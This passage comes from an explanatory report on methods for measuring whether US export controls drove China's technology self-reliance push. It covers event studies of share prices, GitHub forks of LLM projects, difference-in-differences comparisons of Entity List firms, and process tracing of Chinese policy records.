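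The predicted return is a counterfactual and can be wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that the usual method works well for short windows averaged over many events on unrelated dates, but badly for a single event in a turbulent market. If the market falls 6% and the estimate of β is off by 0.3, the abnormal return is off by 1.8 percentage points. They re-examined a study that had found large gains in late 2008 for financial firms with ties to the incoming Treasury Secretary. When they predicted the firms' returns from a mix of other shares that had tracked them beforehand, much like the synthetic control described earlier, the gains disappeared.

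### American firms that lost Chinese customers

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American firms whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List, the Unverified List (for firms whose use of American goods BIS could not check) or a list of military users. The sample has 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 trading days after a listing, the suppliers' shares lost 2.5% relative to the prediction, or $857 million for the average firm and about $130 billion for all of them.

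The timing supports the view that the announcement caused the fall in the shares. Over the ten days before it, they slipped by 0.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero, but by the second day after it the cumulative fall was 2.7%. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also explains why some firms were left out. Washington put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, and two days later prosecutors charged it with stealing secrets from the American memory-chip maker Micron. A fall in Micron's shares that week could have come from the theft rather than the listing, so Micron is not in the sample.

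It is less clear whether the losses then appeared in company accounts. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers' revenue fell 8.6% relative to similar firms, and that operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. But *Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026), which looked only at the Huawei listing, with 545 suppliers and comparable firms, found no significant overall effect on return on assets. Firms that began supplying Huawei after the listing did better than their peers.

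The American losses suggest that investors took the controls seriously and expected sales to China to largely stop. They don't show who would make the missing parts, so they are only a first step in linking the controls to China's push.

### Chinese suppliers gained

In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (2025), Laura Liu, Hongxun Ruan and Yijing Zheng of Peking University identified 126 listed Chinese companies that supplied a firm on the Entity List at some point in the five years before or after its listing. Their share-price test uses suppliers from before the listing, of which there were 74. This matters because a firm that became a supplier afterwards is in the sample because it won the business, so its shares would probably have done well anyway. The researchers dated each event by the earliest news report, which came 1 to 13 days before the listing took effect.

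From five days before the news to five days after, the Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48% more than predicted. American suppliers of the same listed firms lost 2.70%. A later poster by Liu and colleagues reports a window of ten days on each side and a loss of 2.93% for the American firms, but the same 3.48% for the Chinese ones. Windows of such different lengths rarely give the same result to two decimal places, so one of the stated windows may be wrong. The study is still preliminary.

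Investors probably expected Chinese suppliers to take over sales that American competitors had lost, which fits Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell's argument that frightened customers would turn to local firms. But a share price reflects both how much profits might rise and how likely investors think that is. A gain of 3.5% could mean that investors were sure all future profits would rise by 3.5%, or that they saw a one-in-ten chance of a 35% rise.

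A supplier can earn more without improving its products, because a customer that has lost access to the American product may have to buy an inferior local one at a higher price. In the January 2025 draft, suppliers' research spending and patenting did not rise after their customers were listed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the absence of strong foreign competitors may have dampened the suppliers' innovation. The later poster reports instead that suppliers' innovation improved, led by state-owned firms, while the share-price result held in both versions.

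Share prices measure national effort even less directly. Neither Huawei nor the national chip fund has listed shares. A supplier's gain can also be much smaller than its customer's loss, in which case the country is worse off even though the supplier's shareholders gain. The study follows the patents and research budgets of the sanctioned firms' Chinese competitors over several years and finds that both rose, but it has no share-price estimate for these competitors.

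### The sell-off of October 2022

Dating the market reaction to the October 2022 rules takes some care, although the rules seem an ideal event to study because they hit the whole Chinese industry at once. BIS published them on Friday 7 October, when mainland Chinese markets were closed for Golden Week, and trading resumed on Monday the 10th, according to IBKR Campus' *China Returns From Golden Week Holiday, US Semiconductor Ban Weighs On Technology* (2022). Taiwan's market was closed that Monday, according to Jeong's *TSMC Stock Plummets Over 7%*, so TSMC's shares reacted only on Tuesday.

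Chinese chipmakers lost $8.6 billion of market value on the Monday after the announcement, according to China Economic Review's *US controls prompt $8.6bn drop in China chip stocks*. SMIC fell 4% in Hong Kong, Hua Hong 9.4% and Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics 20.2%. *China's Semiconductor Stocks in a Tailspin After U.S. Tightened Export Controls* (Zou, 2022) reported that the processor designer Hygon lost 35% in two days. The toolmaker Naura fell 10%, the most the Shenzhen exchange allows in a day, according to Money Central. A one-day window may therefore miss part of the reaction in Naura's share price.

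All of these are raw falls reported in the press. DW's *Chinese semiconductor shares tumble after US export controls* (2022) allows a rough correction because it reports that an index of Chinese chip firms fell nearly 6% and the STAR Market, Shanghai's technology board, fell 3.6%. The abnormal return is about −2.4% if chip shares normally move one for one with the board, but only about −0.6% if they normally move 1.5 times as much. The STAR Market is also full of chip companies, so some of its fall was an effect of the controls, and subtracting it removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

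The main American index of chip shares fell about 6% on the Friday, but other bad news arrived at the same time. AMD had warned of weak sales the evening before, and *Chip companies are already slumping* (Carpenter, 2022) lists Samsung and Micron among the other firms with gloomy forecasts that autumn.

Investors also knew about part of the rules in advance. Nvidia had disclosed on 31 August 2022 that Washington was restricting sales of its best AI chips to China, and in September Reuters reported that broader rules would follow in October. If a rule would cost a firm 10% of its value and investors think it 80% likely, the share price drops 8% before the announcement and only 2% on the day. An event study therefore measures the rule's effect relative to what investors expected the day before, and they may have expected most of it. Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New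 U.S. Export Curbs* (2024) reports that several Chinese chip firms played down the effect on their business when BIS added 140 more entities to its list in December 2024. A small reaction to a late rule may mean that controls don't matter much, or that earlier controls had already had most of the effect.

Still, the direction of share prices in October 2022 is informative. Naura's shares fell, as did those of the toolmakers ACM Research Shanghai and AMEC. They should have risen if investors had thought the rules would give Chinese toolmakers a captive market. The falls fit Gregory Allen's view that the 2022 rules cut off foreign parts and help that Chinese toolmakers needed, though one of Naura's units had also just been added to a US list. But Naura later rose in the world rankings of toolmakers. Either investors were too pessimistic that Monday, or Naura would have grown even faster with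 American components, and its share price can't show which.

### Copying code on GitHub

Some kinds of activity leave daily records too. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted weekly forks per project on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. A fork is a copy of someone's project that a programmer makes to use or change. They studied the five weeks before and after each of four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022 (mainly a subsidy law for American chip factories) and the export controls of 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. They compared each week with the one just before the event.

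The researchers first subtract the change among American programmers from the change among Chinese ones, for projects related to large language models (LLMs). They then subtract the same difference for all other projects, which should remove anything that affects Chinese programming in general. In the first comparison, forks of LLM projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one. The gap was widest around the export-control dates. The researchers interpret this as Chinese developers turning to open models that nobody can withhold from them, though they describe it as an association.

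ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 model, the best-known rival explanation, came out too late to have caused these reactions. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the window for that autumn's controls closed on 11 November. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, two weeks after the last window closed.

The release of DeepSeek's V3 on 26 December 2024 is a real problem because it falls inside the window for the December rules. Training the model took about two months, so DeepSeek must have started before the rules existed, and the rules did not cause any rush to copy its code. The 2023 window has the same problem because it includes the releases of Zhipu's ChatGLM3 in late October and DeepSeek's first coding model in early November. So does the August 2022 window. The study counts a project as LLM-related if it is on a list of generative AI projects, which could well include the image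 generator Stable Diffusion, released on 22 August that year.

Holidays also distort the comparison. The week before 7 October 2022 was Golden Week, when many Chinese programmers were away, so the weeks that follow look busy by comparison. The last window includes Christmas, when Americans stop work and most Chinese do not. Subtracting the other projects corrects for this only if a holiday lowers forks by the same number in both groups.

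The study's definition of "Chinese" may be its weakest part. It counts any fork made at hour 17 or earlier as Chinese and any later one as American. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese series runs from 8 a.m. to nearly 2 a.m. in Beijing, which also covers the whole working day in India, most of Europe's, and the morning in New York. The American series gets the remaining six hours. Because the study measures the number of forks rather than a percentage, a worldwide surge would look bigger in the longer series. For example, if a project got 1.2 forks a week in the long period and 0.4 in the short one (invented figures), a 10% rise everywhere would add 0.12 to the Chinese series and 0.04 to the American one, a threefold difference. The reported rises differ by a factor of twelve, so the unequal hours probably explain only part of the gap.

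Even a clean result would apply only to software. Chinese programmers also copied many American open models, and copying a model such as Meta's Llama is closer to using foreign technology than to replacing it.

### Leaks, slow responses and the choice of dates

An analyst who suspects a leak can start the window earlier, but a longer window adds noise. If a share's abnormal return is typically about 2% a day in either direction, the total over three days is typically off by 3.5%, and over 31 days by 11%. Averaging 250 independent events reduces that 11% to 0.7%, which is why the New York Fed study could detect a fall of 2.5% that would be undetectable in a single firm. Drift before an announcement doesn't prove there was a leak. Shares of companies about to join the S&P 500 seem to rise beforehand, as if investors had guessed, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that the rise vanished when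 they predicted the shares' normal returns better.

The more serious limit, for a question about a national push, is that responses are slow. Chip factories take years to build. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) note in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that the effects of a listing may unfold gradually as firms use up their inventories and change their technology. YMTC started removing American technology the year after the ZTE ban, so a five-week window would have missed it. The changes that appear within weeks are mostly in prices and orders, and some of those orders are stockpiling. Finding no reaction in a short window is therefore poor evidence that a policy had no effect on what a country builds.

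The US has acted against Chinese technology so often that an analyst can choose among many dates. Someone who tests ten dates on which nothing happened, at the usual 5% level, has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Jin and colleagues chose well-known dates, and nothing suggests that they picked them after seeing the results. But they mention further restrictions in 2024 that are not among their four events, and interest in language models was rising for most of the period, so many other dates might also have shown a rise.

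Placebo dates can test whether a gap this large often appears by chance. The analyst draws four dates at random from the same years, away from the real ones, runs the same calculation, and repeats this a thousand times. If 300 of the thousand draws give a gap of 0.131 or more, the gap at the real dates is not unusual, but if only ten do, it probably is. The GitHub study reports no such test. Placebo dates would not rule out the release of DeepSeek's V3 as a cause of the gap, because it came three weeks after the December 2024 rules. To check that, the analyst would have to drop the forks of DeepSeek's own projects and see how much of the gap is left.

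## What do comparisons of sanctioned and unsanctioned firms show?

Economists study responses that take years rather than weeks by comparing firms subject to a policy with similar firms that are not. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a worldwide chip shortage, cancels out.

### Difference-in-differences

The method takes the change in the sanctioned group and subtracts the change over the same period in the unsanctioned one. If sanctioned firms raise research spending by 40% and the others by 25% (invented figures), the estimated effect is 15 points. With many firms and years, researchers usually estimate an equation such as

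y_ft = β·(Treat_f × Post_t) + θ_f + λ_t + e_ft

y_ft is the outcome for firm f in year t, often a logarithm. Treat_f is 1 for sanctioned firms and 0 for the others, and Post_t is 1 once the sanctions have begun. θ_f is a constant for each firm that accounts for lasting differences such as size. λ_t is a constant for each year that accounts for whatever happened to all firms that year. e_ft is the remainder, and β is the estimated effect.

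β is the true effect only if the two groups would have changed alike without the sanctions. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can check it fully, since it concerns a counterfactual. It also depends on the choice of scale. As with the GitHub forks, the same percentage growth in both groups looks like an effect if the analyst counts amounts and one group started out larger. Sanctioned Chinese firms are in fact much larger than others. In the data of Albertson and colleagues their average revenue was 700 million yuan before sanctions, against 142 million for the other firms in the same industries.

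Researchers usually defend the assumption with a chart. They replace Post_t with a separate indicator for each year, leave out the year before the sanctions as the baseline, and plot the estimate for every other year. If the estimates before the sanctions are near zero and the later ones are not, the two groups moved together until the sanctions began.

That is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose sanctioned firms were already pulling ahead by 2 points a year, and each dot has a standard error of 3 points. Three years before the base year, the dot would be expected at −6, two standard errors from zero, so a test would detect the drift only about half the time. In the first four years of sanctions, the same drift would put the dots at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The study would report an average effect of about 5 points even though the sanctions had done nothing.

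The economist Jonathan Roth showed in 2022 that such tests often miss drifts big enough to matter, and that the resulting bias can be larger in studies that pass. Each dot is measured relative to the base year. An upward drift is easiest to miss when the base year happens to be unusually low, and a low base year also raises every dot after the sanctions.

In 2023, Roth and Ashesh Rambachan proposed a better use of the early dots. The analyst asks how far from parallel the trends would have to be to overturn the result, rather than whether they were parallel. Suppose the estimated effect in the first year is 5 points, and the largest year-to-year departure from parallel trends before the sanctions was 2 points. If later departures were no larger, the true effect lies between 3 and 7, leaving sampling error aside. If they could be three times as large, it lies between −1 and 11. The estimated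 range stays above zero as long as later departures are less than two and a half times the largest earlier one, and readers can judge whether larger departures are plausible.

### Firms sanctioned in different years

Washington has added Chinese firms to the Entity List in batches since 1997. This can bias the simple equation's estimate, because the equation uses firms sanctioned early as a comparison group for firms sanctioned later. Suppose sanctions cut a firm's revenue by 10 points each year, starting in the year it is listed. One firm is listed in 2019 and another in 2022. Both lose 10 points between 2021 and 2022, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero, although the sanctions hurt both.

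In 2021 Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a method that avoids these comparisons. For firms first sanctioned in year g, the effect in year t is

ATT(g, t) = (average change from g − 1 to t among firms sanctioned in g) − (average change from g − 1 to t among firms not yet sanctioned by t)

The analyst calculates this for every pair of g and t and then averages the results by the number of years since sanctioning.

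Their method still assumes that firms do not respond before their own sanctions begin. YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology in 2019, but the United States did not add it to the Entity List until December 2022. For those three years, a study would count YMTC as an unsanctioned firm and subtract its efforts from those of the sanctioned firms.

### The American rule of 2007

An older American rule offers an unusually good comparison group. In July 2006 BIS proposed requiring a licence to export goods in 77 product categories if the exporter knew that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. After companies objected, BIS reviewed each category's military value, how much of it Americans exported and whether other countries sold it, and dropped 18. The final rule of June 2007 covered the remaining 59.

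*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with manufacturers that had imported only the 18 dropped ones. This team is different from the Peking University team that studied share prices. The sample has about 10,000 firms and runs to 2013. BIS had considered all 77 products sensitive, so the two groups should be more alike than importers of sensitive products and importers of ordinary goods.

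After the rule, firms in the first group were 18 percentage points less likely than the comparison firms to import controlled products from the United States. The value of their controlled imports from the whole world fell by 55%, so they did not fully replace the US products with imports from elsewhere. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1%. The increases began soon after 2007, lasted to the end of the data, and came mainly from private firms.

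The 49.1% depends on the unit of money used, which is arbitrary. About two thirds of the firms reported no research in a typical year before 2007, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used a substitute called the inverse hyperbolic sine. With this substitute, a smaller unit makes a firm's move from zero to any spending count as a larger increase. The survey appears to count in thousands of yuan. Counting in single yuan would add about 0.25 to the estimated coefficient of 0.395 (the 3.6-percentage-point increase in the share of firms doing research, times the logarithm of 1,000), and the estimated rise would be about 90%. Jiafeng Chen and Roth warned economists about this problem in 2024. The shares of firms that do any research or file any patent don't depend on the unit, and they changed much less.

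Liu and colleagues also tried two other comparisons. The first pairs each importer of controlled products with the importer of dropped products most similar in size, research, patents and growth before 2007. The second, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the comparison firms and the earlier years so that the two groups follow parallel trends before the rule. It works like the synthetic control described earlier, but with firms instead of countries.

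| Share of firms with | Main comparison | Matched pairs | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any research spending | +3.6 points | +2.2, could be chance | +2.3, could be chance |
| Any patent application | +2.8 points | +5.3 points | +1.5, could be chance |
| Any patent related to controlled products | +1.1 points | +6.7 points | +1.2 points |

Only the related patents rise clearly in all three columns. They are also the most relevant to a push, because they cover the technologies that the United States was withholding. However, the columns describe quite different firms. In the matched sample, 83% of firms already did research before the rule, compared with 32% in the main sample, so few could start doing it afterward. The synthetic method needs firms with data for every year, which cuts the sample by about two thirds and makes any effect harder to detect. It still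 shows a clear rise in the amount of research spending, which the matched sample does not.

The fall in imports may partly reflect how the researchers chose the firms. Firms in the first group had bought a controlled product before 2007, and those in the comparison group had not. A factory that bought a lathe in 2005 may not need another in 2009, and some comparison firms will buy their first, so the gap would narrow after 2007 even without the rule. But the controlled products' share of China's total imports from the United States also fell after 2007, and that figure doesn't depend on which firms the researchers chose.

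### Did China's 2006 plan favour the same products?

The long-range science plan that China adopted in 2006 is a serious rival explanation, because it came a year before the rule and supported some of the technologies the rule controlled. Besides chips, its priority projects included numerically controlled machine tools, large aircraft and wireless broadband. Of the 59 controlled products, 15 are metalworking machine tools, five are aircraft engines or their parts, and eight are telephone or radio equipment, 28 in all. Among the 18 dropped products, only a gear-cutting machine and an instrument for testing telecoms equipment are in similar categories. The others include textile machinery, laboratory reagents and glass rods.

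Chinese firms working with the controlled products may therefore have received more state support after 2006 than the comparison firms, regardless of what BIS did. In 2008 China also introduced a lower tax rate for certified high-tech firms, which had to spend a minimum share of their sales on research. Radio equipment makers probably qualified more easily than textile makers.

The plan may not explain all of the rise in research spending and patents. Many firms in the first group only used the machine tools that the plan wanted China to make, so they had no obvious claim on its money. The results also barely changed when the researchers allowed for different trends in state-owned and private firms and for changes in tariffs and trade. But the main equation does not allow for separate trends in each industry. The matched comparison does, and there the rise in research spending shrinks enough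 that it could be due to chance, while the rise in patents remains. The plan may therefore account for much of the rise in research spending, but it is a less convincing explanation of the rise in patents.

### Does a result from 2007 apply to 2022?

The 2007 study is good evidence that losing American supplies can lead Chinese firms to patent more in the same technologies. Its figures are much harder to apply to the 2022 controls, because the 59 products include no chips and only one, an instrument for checking wafers, is made specifically for the chip industry. A chipmaker would also find it much harder to replace the newest lithography machines, which only one company in the world can build, than a firm would to design a passable substitute for an American lathe.

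China had also changed. In 2007 most of the affected firms did no research, so even a modest push would show up as firms starting research. By 2022 the main chip firms had large research budgets and state backing, and had spent four years expecting to lose American supplies. The same shock might have added less effort because so much research was already under way, or more because there were many more engineers to hire.

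The 2022 rules also have no obvious comparison group, because they apply to all of China. Researchers could copy the 2007 study and compare firms that used to import the restricted chips and tools with firms that imported similar goods just below the limits. But the move into mature chips described earlier would have affected the second group too.

### The Entity List studies

Most firm comparisons since 2018 concern the Entity List. Below, "sanctioned" means that a firm or its group is on that list, and "quoted" means that a firm's shares trade on a stock exchange.

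Several teams find that sanctioned firms innovate more. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, studied the share of resources firms devote to research. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, paired sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned ones. Zhang, Lee and Lou, in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the strongest response among firms facing fierce competition and high costs. Liu and colleagues at Peking University also report more research and patents.

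The other findings are less favourable to China. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, found fewer patents. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no change in research spending, and reported the same result in the journal version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026). *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) found more patents of lower quality. Yu, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied the years before the ZTE ban and found that innovation fell at first and pressure towards self-reliance came later. Albertson and colleagues measured firms' size and finances, not their research.

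| Study | Sample | Years | Outcome | Result for sanctioned firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Quoted manufacturers | 2013–2022 | Research intensity | Up 16.58% the next year; patents flat or down |
| Anwar and colleagues | Sanctioned and matched firms | 1997–2021 | Innovation | Up, also in related industries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quoted firms | 2017–2022 | Patents, research spending | Both up |
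| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | 2,891 quoted manufacturers | 2015–2023 | Invention patents | Number up, quality down |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Quoted manufacturers and IT firms | 2015–2022 | Research spending | No clear change |
| Cao and colleagues | About 28,000 patenting firms, 182 of them sanctioned | 2006–2021 | Invention patents | Down 9.9%; down 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Yu and colleagues | Quoted firms | 2010–2017 | Innovation | Down at first, later pressure to self-reliance |
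| Albertson and colleagues | 149 sanctioned firms | 2012–2024 | Revenue, jobs, assets | Down 58%, 33% and 36% |

The studies in this table mostly draw on the same few hundred firms and the same stock-exchange data, so they will share many errors. Counting the rows marked "up" would therefore be a poor way to use the table.

The years a study covers also matter, because a study that starts in 1997 and one that starts in 2017 are partly about different policies. According to Hayakawa and Yang, the US sanctioned 42 Chinese organisations between 1997 and 2010 and added 411 between 2018 and 2022. The first organisations listed were mostly nuclear weapons and aerospace institutes, while the later ones include makers of chips, phones and AI software.

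### Which patents, and whose?

The clearest disagreement is between Cao and colleagues, who find fewer patents, and the studies that find more, partly because they count different things. Cao and colleagues use a worldwide database, leave out minor patent types and count each invention once, however many countries it is filed in. They also adjust for quality, using how often later patents cite each one. The fall in patents is larger after this adjustment, which is consistent with the lower quality that *Trading Quality for Quantity?* reports.

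A rising number of patents is weak evidence of progress in China, where local governments have long paid firms to file them. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Chinese patents have become narrower and less innovative over time. A sanctioned firm that wants to show Beijing it is working hard on self-reliance can file more patents within months, much faster than it can develop a new etching machine.

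Two studies could also find opposite effects and both be right, because they sampled different mixes of firms. The whole fall that Cao and colleagues found comes from sanctioned firms that had previously worked with American inventors. After joining the list, these firms collaborated less with Americans and patented less. Sanctioned firms without American partners filed more patents overall, mainly because more of them filed at least one in a given year. If, to use invented numbers, sanctions cut patents by 25% at firms with American partners and raised them by 5% at the rest, a sample split evenly between the two would show a fall of 10%, but a sample where one firm in ten had American partners would show a rise of 2%.

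*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found similarly uneven effects in a different measure, the patents that Chinese and American applicants filed in each other's countries from 2015 to 2020. Across about 39,000 technical fields, the friction had no clear effect overall but did significant harm in a limited number of fields, especially those that depend on basic science.

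### Strong firms, subsidies and ratios

Washington tends to pick leading firms. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive firms and firms with larger subsidies were more likely to be put on the list. Such firms might have raised their research spending faster than others even without sanctions, and Hayakawa and Yang criticise Hu and colleagues for not correcting for this.

Hayakawa and Yang's correction for selection is fairly limited. They match firms on productivity, equipment per worker, state ownership and subsidies, but not on earlier research spending. Selection can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because they found no clear rise in research even before they matched the firms. They suggest that the period studied or the way of calculating the margin of error may explain the difference. They also follow firms only to the year after sanctioning, which is short for a research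 programme.

Hayakawa and Yang offer another explanation for the positive results. Several studies measure research intensity, which is research spending divided by total assets or sales, so it can rise because assets or sales fall. In Hayakawa and Yang's main comparison, sanctioned firms' assets fell by about 6% while research spending stayed the same, which alone raises the ratio by about 6% (1 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 1.064). Assets would have to fall by 14% to produce the 16.58% rise that Hu and colleagues found, so falling assets probably explain only part of it. The fall in assets is also uncertain, because it disappears when Hayakawa and Yang use the method of Callaway and Sant'Anna.

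Huawei's case shows that the ratio of research spending to revenue can mislead. The company spent about 142 billion yuan on research in both 2020 and 2021, but its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, so research rose from about 16% of revenue to 22%. The amounts spent are more informative. By Hayakawa and Yang's figures, Huawei's research spending grew by about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018, jumped by 30% in 2019, the year of its listing, and then grew by about 7% a year until 2022, so either side could cite part of the series.

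Subsidies also complicate these comparisons. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to sanctioned firms rose by about 23% in the first year, mostly among firms whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Firms under case-by-case review instead built up their inventories, presumably while they could still get supplies. Hu and colleagues also identify subsidies and inventories as channels through which the sanctions increased research, and found a stronger effect among firms that Chinese industrial policy already supported.

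Beijing may have subsidized these firms to compensate them for the sanctions, in which case the subsidies are part of what the sanctions caused. But the firms that Washington considers dangerous are often the same ones that Beijing considers promising. If Beijing was already about to raise their subsidies under Made in China 2025, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the research funded by those subsidies to the sanctions. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to know when and why officials decided on the subsidies.

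### Shrinking firms

Albertson and colleagues report by far the largest effects. Sanctioned firms' revenue fell by 35% relative to comparable firms in the first year, and the gap reached 82% after five years. They found no significant change in profits or in solvency (roughly, the share of a firm's assets not financed by debt). They conclude that sanctions shrink firms but usually don't drive them out of business.

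The results cover only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, because the rest lacked enough data. Each firm had to have reported for at least three years after it was sanctioned. Any firm that collapsed sooner is missing, so the study provides little evidence about survival. The five-year figure comes only from firms sanctioned before 2020.

The largest companies also seem to be missing from the sample. Its sanctioned firms had 637 employees on average, with a standard deviation of 373, which would be far higher if even one firm had 50,000 workers. Huawei employs around 200,000 people, and China's technological push depends far more on firms like it than on firms with a few hundred employees. By contrast, Hayakawa and Yang, who studied publicly traded firms that are probably larger, found no clear change in total income.

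Another source of disagreement is which firms count as sanctioned. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* counts publicly traded firms that belong to a sanctioned group. The aircraft maker AVIC, for example, is not publicly traded, but 14 of its subsidiaries are. Hayakawa and Yang do the same, although they note that the licence requirement does not automatically extend to separate companies in the group. Counting firms that could still legally buy American goods will usually make the sanctions look weaker than they were.

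We cannot tell from a firm's lower revenue whether it is trying harder to develop its own technology. A company that loses access to American parts may sell less for years while it spends the money it has on replacing them. Albertson and colleagues did not measure research, so their result is compatible with any of the findings about effort in the table.

### Domestic suppliers

Share prices suggest investors expected sanctioned firms to replace American parts with Chinese ones. If they do, some of the most important effects will appear at unsanctioned firms. There is some evidence that this happened.

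In the 2007 study, Liu and colleagues compared 1,321 Chinese suppliers of controlled products with 677 suppliers of dropped ones. The suppliers of controlled products became 4.4 percentage points more likely to apply for a related patent in a given year, and their related patents rose by 361%. The percentage is large because the starting number was close to zero, and the rise amounts to about seven extra patents a year for every hundred suppliers. Their other patents did not clearly change. We would expect this pattern if customers were asking for replacements for particular American goods.

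The weak point is how the researchers identified suppliers. The tax invoice data start in 2014, so they took the suppliers from that year and assumed that the same firms had been suppliers since 2000. A firm may have become a supplier by 2014 because it developed a good substitute after the rule, in which case it is in the sample because it succeeded. The comparison group has the same problem, but the rule created new openings only for makers of the controlled products, so comparing the two groups may not remove the bias.

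Cao and colleagues studied where sanctioned firms got their ideas rather than their goods. They identified 40 technical fields in which sanctioned firms were important and used patent citations to trace the fields that these 40 drew on. Chinese firms in those source fields filed slightly more patents after the sanctions. Firms that built on technology from the 40 fields filed fewer, as did unsanctioned firms working in them.

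Liu and colleagues at Peking University disagree about the sanctioned firms' competitors, finding that their research and patents rose. They also found that firms in the suppliers' industries increased research, patents and staff, and Anwar and colleagues report spillovers across industries too. If unsanctioned firms responded in either direction, they are a flawed comparison group, just as countries affected by the controls would be for a synthetic China.

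### Why firm results do not add up to a national effect

This problem is most serious when the response comes from Beijing. Suppose sanctioned firms, which do a fifth of the country's research, raise research spending by 30%, and unsanctioned firms raise theirs by 25%. The national total then grows by 26%. The comparison gives an effect of 5 percentage points, but that doesn't measure how much research the sanctions added nationally.

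| What explains the 25%? | Growth of all firms without sanctions | What the method reports | Effect on national research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier plans | 25% | 5 points | +1 point |
| A national programme that the sanctions set off | 0% | 5 points | +26 points |
| Earlier plans, less money that Beijing moved to sanctioned firms | 27% | 5 points | −1 point |

The firm data are identical in every row. In the equation, the national programme is part of λ_t, the constant for each year, which researchers include to remove changes common to all firms. Neither a larger sample nor a perfect match between the firms would help distinguish the rows.

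In the last row, sanctioned firms gain 3 points and the others lose 2, because subsidies and engineers that go to one firm are not available to another. The sanctions would appear to have increased innovation even though they slightly reduced China's total research.

Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote, suggesting that the trade war may have changed innovation in the same direction at sanctioned and unsanctioned firms. Their finding of no difference between the groups therefore fits either a large national response to American policy or no response.

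Several measures that matter most for the national push reach far beyond the sanctioned firms. The national chip fund invests in both sanctioned and unsanctioned firms, and the reported requirement that new factories use a minimum share of Chinese machines applies to both. The firm studies also usually give every company equal weight, so a small drone maker counts as much as the largest chipmaker. Studies that use only publicly traded firms leave out Huawei.

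Comparing chip firms with firms further from the sanctions, such as textile makers, would keep most of the national response in the estimate, because textile makers got little from any chip programme. But Made in China 2025 already favoured chips over textiles, and the two industries were on different paths before the ZTE ban. The estimate would therefore also include the effects of existing policy, whereas a close comparison group would remove the effects of Beijing's response to the sanctions.

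## What do the rival's own documents and decisions show?

Records of what Beijing decided, and when, are better evidence of whether American sanctions set off a national programme than comparisons between firms, which cannot show this. Political scientists call the use of such records process tracing. They work out which documents, decisions and order of events a causal explanation implies, then check whether these exist.

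### Four tests for a clue

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera proposed asking how likely we are to find a clue if the story is true, and how likely if it is false. He derived four tests from the answers. Andrew Bennett later classified the tests by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting the story, and many students now learn the version in Collier (2011).

| Test | If the clue turns up | If it does not |
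|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The story is slightly more plausible | The story is slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The story survives | The story fails |
| Smoking gun | The story is nearly proven | Little changes |
| Doubly decisive | The story is proven and its rivals fail | The story fails |

Xi Jinping said in September 2018 that protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach" (Wang and Zhou 2018, *Xi Jinping says trade war pushes China to rely on itself*). This is weak evidence that US sanctions caused the push, because a leader whose mind they had changed would probably say this, but so would one who wanted to blame Washington for a policy he already had.

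The claim that American controls gave China the aim of making its own chips fails a hoop test. If it were true, the aim should be missing from Chinese policy before April 2018, but the 2006 science plan contains it. The controls may still have made an old aim more urgent.

The best candidate for direct evidence that US policy influenced a Chinese chip company is the case of the memory-chip maker YMTC, which began removing American technology in 2019, before any significant control applied to it. Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war*, published in 2021, reports that YMTC scored each supplier for geopolitical risk based on where its parts came from, down to the screws. American parts counted as the riskiest, followed by Japanese, European and finally Chinese ones. A company that only wanted to support Chinese industry would have had no reason to rank American parts as riskier than Japanese ones.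 YMTC's factory started production in 2019, so it would have been reviewing suppliers around then anyway, but an ordinary review would not have ranked American parts as the riskiest. Fear of US restrictions almost certainly shaped the campaign. If other companies kept no such scores, that would be little evidence that they lacked the same fear.

Doubly decisive clues are rare and tend to settle only narrow questions. One is whether Huawei started making AI chips because Washington put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei had unveiled its first two, the Ascend 310 and the Ascend 910, on 10 October 2018, so it must have started before the listing.

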